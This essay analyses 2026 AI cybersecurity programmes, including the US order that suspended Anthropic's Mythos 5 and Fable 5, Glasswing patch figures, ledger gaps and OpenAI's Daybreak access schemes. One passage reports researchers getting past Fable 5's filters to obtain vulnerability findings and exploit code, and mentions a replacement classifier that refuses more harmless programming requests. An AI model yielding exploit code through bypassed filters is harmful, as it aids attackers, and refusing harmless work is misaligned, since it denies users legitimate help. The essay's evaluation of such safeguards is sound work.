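On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a government order to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

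OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, faced a milder restriction two weeks later. The government asked the company to begin with a small preview, and OpenAI agreed. The preview included around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | |
| 12 June | Government order, both models switched off | |
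| 26 June | A small group of US defenders may use Mythos 5 again | Limited preview at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 7 July | | Administration approves a broad release |
| 9 July | | Public release |

Documents from both sides support the dates for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported on the Commerce letter of 26 June, which left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". For GPT-5.6, a source confirmed the government's approval to Axios, and Quartz (2026) reported the public release two days later.

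The order against Anthropic followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special danger, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its test was simple to repeat, and the company named the models it had used, including one from OpenAI and one from Moonshot that could do both tasks.

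Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless programming requests.

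The order cut defenders off from Mythos 5, a model meant for them, for two weeks. Their work probably did not stop, because Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which should have included Mythos Preview. OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, but objected to making it permanent. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes OpenAI's complaint that such limits keep the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

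### From finding to repair

Anthropic has published several sets of figures on software flaws that are easy to confuse. They differ in whether they cover partners' own products or open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself, and in whether they count all flaws or only those rated high or critical.

| Software | Severity | Date | Found or suspected | Reported to maintainers | Known to have a patch |
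|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' own | Serious | 22 May | More than 10,000 | Does not apply | No total given |
| Open source | Serious | 22 May | 6,202 | 530 | 75 |
| Open source | All | 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Open source | All | 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The 75 patches and the 10,000 flaws are counts for different software, so their ratio, less than 1%, is not the share of flaws that defenders had repaired.

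The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks, and from the company's dashboard, as quoted the next day in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By then, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 suspected serious flaws. They found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 of those were serious. Aspen Digital's summary treats all 1,587 as serious, which overstates the number of confirmed serious flaws by 45%.

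Repairs went much better where organisations could fix their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Business customers using the public model Opus 4.7 instead of Mythos patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to these companies fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

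Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported open-source flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Across all severities, total reports grew by about 21 a day, while total patches grew by only about three a day. Some of the unpatched flaws may not need a patch, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an independent check. The latest dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) counts a patch once maintainers release it, whether or not users have installed it.

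### Why so few patches?

Anthropic gave three explanations in May. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the company may miss the patch. And many maintainers had more reports than they could handle.

The 90-day explanation was reasonable in May, but it no longer applied to the early reports by November. By 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported, and by November all of those reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for those flaws, they would cover only 39% of them. The share could be somewhat higher if many early reports were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered some totals in November because of duplicates.

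Nobody knows how many unannounced patches there are. Anthropic uses Claude to look for them, but it presumably misses some. The evidence that maintainers are overloaded is better, since several asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a volunteer handling five such reports one at a time would need ten weeks.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's results make that claim hard to accept in full, though Mozilla compared Mythos only with an older Anthropic model.

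Coordinated disclosure required Anthropic to withhold some details, but the company publishes a ledger with a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the full description. Once the description becomes public, anyone can recalculate the code and check that Anthropic has not changed the description. This partly addresses Schneier's complaint, but a hash can't show that a flaw is real or that anyone has fixed it.

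### The ledger that did not add up

In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the ledger with the dashboard in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but only 202 ledger entries were labeled "fixed". Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it enough.

A delay in publication could explain most of the gap. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before it reveals which project a flaw was in, so that users have time to update. If it also waits until then to label the entry as fixed, the ledger will always lag behind the dashboard. Known patches rose from 97 on 22 May to 421 in the update of 26 August, or about 3.4 a day. At that rate, a 45-day delay would account for about 150 of the 219 patches missing from the ledger. Anthropic does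 not define exactly when an entry's label changes, so this is only a likely explanation. It also fits a similar gap in June, when VulnCheck found 27 fixed entries in the ledger while Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories.

Garrity also criticizes the quality of the findings. The ledger contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries, more than the number of fixed ones, although Anthropic said that 91.4% of its reviewed findings were real. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if it adds nothing to security because someone else has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Garrity cites the download tool curl, where five reported flaws turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

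He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that highly. Claude looks much better in Anthropic's own comparison, where its ratings exactly matched those of the outside security firms 88% of the time. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they may know that an alarming flaw is in a part that attackers can't normally reach. By their standard, Anthropic's early counts of serious open-source flaws may be nearly twice as high as they should be.

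### What would show fewer attacks?

None of these figures shows how many attacks the patches prevented. According to Just Security, attackers have historically used only 5–6% of known vulnerabilities. At that rate, they would have used about 35 of the 629 patched open-source flaws if nobody had fixed them. AI may raise the rate by making exploits easier to develop.

One hacking contest offers a limited example of a better measure, the number of attackers a repair stops. At Pwn2Own Berlin, teams compete to break into popular software with attacks they have prepared in secret. OpenAI reports that one of its models found a flaw in Firefox, which Mozilla patched two days before the contest. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a successful attack on it. If those five teams were all relying on the same flaw, one repair stopped them all. Real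 attackers do not register in advance, however, and they can keep using an old flaw against anyone who has not updated.

To measure the effect on real attacks, researchers could set up decoy servers and record how often intruders try to exploit flaws that defenders had already found and fixed. They could also check whether break-ins through the scanned software became rarer after April 2026 than break-ins through similar software that nobody had scanned. Counting incidents among the partners would not be enough. If each of 200 partners had a 10% chance of a serious break-in each year, there would be about 20 break-ins, and preventing a quarter of them would leave 15. But the yearly number would normally vary by about four through chance alone, so a drop of that size in one year would be weak evidence that early access had helped.

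Companies with more applicants than places could run a much better test. They could admit some small utilities by lottery, offer the rest a place a year later, and have an independent party count the exploitable flaws on both groups' internet-facing machines. Such flaws are far more common than break-ins, so a difference between the groups would show up sooner.

### OpenAI's wider net

OpenAI admitted more defenders but gave them different levels of access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets verified defenders use models that refuse fewer security tasks, and reserves the least restricted tools for a smaller group. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) contrast this with Anthropic's small cohort, but say that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that needed it most.

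Patch the Planet, the programme behind the PHP discovery, came closer to one for open-source software. Trail of Bits' engineers check findings, ask maintainers what help they want and write patches, and the maintainers decide what to accept. In the first round, the engineers worked on 19 projects, identified hundreds of problems and got dozens of patches accepted. A month earlier, Anthropic had known of 97 patches in 281 projects. The totals are not directly comparable, but OpenAI's approach puts more human help into each project, which makes it harder to extend to thousands.

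In late August more than 150 organisations joined OpenAI in an open letter calling for collective action before attackers gain the advantage. On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says the money will pay for subsidised access, training and technical support, and that the company wants defenders to use the access within six months. OpenAI is giving priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, small banks, charities and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. The wider Daybreak programme already served 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. It has two levels, Blue for common defensive work and Red for more sensitive tasks, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable.

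In August, Anthropic also added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its product for scanning companies' code, and started a $35 million fund for open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). In October, it began its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to firms that already protect power grids and water utilities. The founding partners include Dragos and Nozomi Networks, which specialise in industrial systems, and Rockwell Automation, which makes them.

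| Programme | Who gets help | What they get | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 mostly large organisations | Mythos and usage credits | How many of the partners' flaws have patches |
| Daybreak Blue and Red | Verified defenders | Models with fewer restrictions | How much they have repaired |
| Patch the Planet | Open-source projects, 19 at first | Engineers who check findings and write patches | Whether it can grow |
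| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Operators with few resources, first in the US | Subsidised access, training and support | How many small operators will use it |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Security firms that serve operators | Models, engineers and threat research | Who pays, and how to install fixes safely |

### Access without staff

Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that operators of essential services have long lacked the money, people and time to improve their defences. A subsidised model solves only part of the money problem. Suppose a small water utility scans its systems and finds 60 possible flaws. If its only engineer needs four hours to investigate each and can spare five hours a week, checking them all will take 48 weeks. If outside experts first reduce the list to the ten that matter, checking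 will take eight weeks, so the experts would help this utility more than a better model would.

OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, combines access with training and hands-on help. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that OpenAI has not said how many organisations are in the first group. Others have to apply, and applying guarantees neither funding nor access, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Under a separate policy for government bodies, OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue at half price but charges the standard commercial price for Red, the stronger option. A small town that wants Red and gets no credits would therefore pay the same rate as a large company.

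Anthropic's October programme takes the more practical route of working through firms that already know the operators' equipment. The company acknowledged that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). It has also offered help to more than half of the US states. But *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) found it unclear who would pay for using the models, or how the firms would test and install fixes without interrupting service. A utility too small to employ a security firm may not benefit at all.

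Hospitals face similar limits. Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations" because they run important systems but have underinvested in security for years. A hospital needs staff who can supervise a new tool without disrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside such organisations and testing tools on simulated copies of their systems first. An American government programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and one team is building simulated hospitals to test them.

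Volunteer maintainers received the programme's findings, but not necessarily the time or money to act on them. Anthropic initially promised $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations to groups that support maintainers, although fixing flaws soon proved to be the bottleneck. The August fund partly corrects this imbalance.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic for fewer reports, while others asked for everything it had found. The company now offers projects a free, opt-in scanner. No person checks the scanner's reports or suggested fixes, so they arrive sooner but may be wrong. A project with several paid developers may welcome them, but someone who maintains a small library at weekends would probably do better with a report of one confirmed flaw and a finished patch.

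### Countries without access

The June expansion reached organisations in friendly countries such as Germany, Japan, India and Australia. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 countries, based on a Financial Times report, and none is in Africa or Latin America. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, only US organisations with government approval could use Mythos 5, which excluded organisations in these friendly countries. The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether the EU would get access.

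Organisations without early access still benefit when widely used software is repaired. A Kenyan hospital that installs the latest version of Firefox gets the same 271 fixes as an American one. But American partners have no reason to scan a Kenyan supplier's billing system, and organisations in countries without access have to find flaws in such software with weaker models. Just Security expects many of them to move to cloud services from companies that do have access. This would give them faster patches, but more of the world's essential services would depend on the same few suppliers and could fail together.

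### Who should choose the defenders?

According to Just Security, European allies asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. The complaint has merit because Anthropic chose most of the members, and a water company that was turned away had no independent body to appeal to. Several launch partners also sell security products and gain an advantage over competitors without access.

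However, the choice could not wait for a new law, and starting with the makers of shared software probably protected more people than giving each country an equal number of places would have. The government's decisions in June were not obviously better. It first took Mythos 5 away from everyone, including American defenders, and then gave it back only to organisations on an approved list. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that when standards are unknown and legal authority is disputed, a company's relations with officials may matter as much as its model's safety.

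Whoever chooses which defenders get early access could defend the choice more easily if it followed published rules. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest ranking defenders by how many others they can protect and by how much harm a breach would cause. Microsoft and Cloudflare would rank high on the first test, while a regional hospital or a waterworks would also qualify on the second. Developers could reserve some places for each group, give reasons when they refuse an applicant, and let an outside body hear appeals. The smallest operators should also get help from people who can check the findings and install the fixes.
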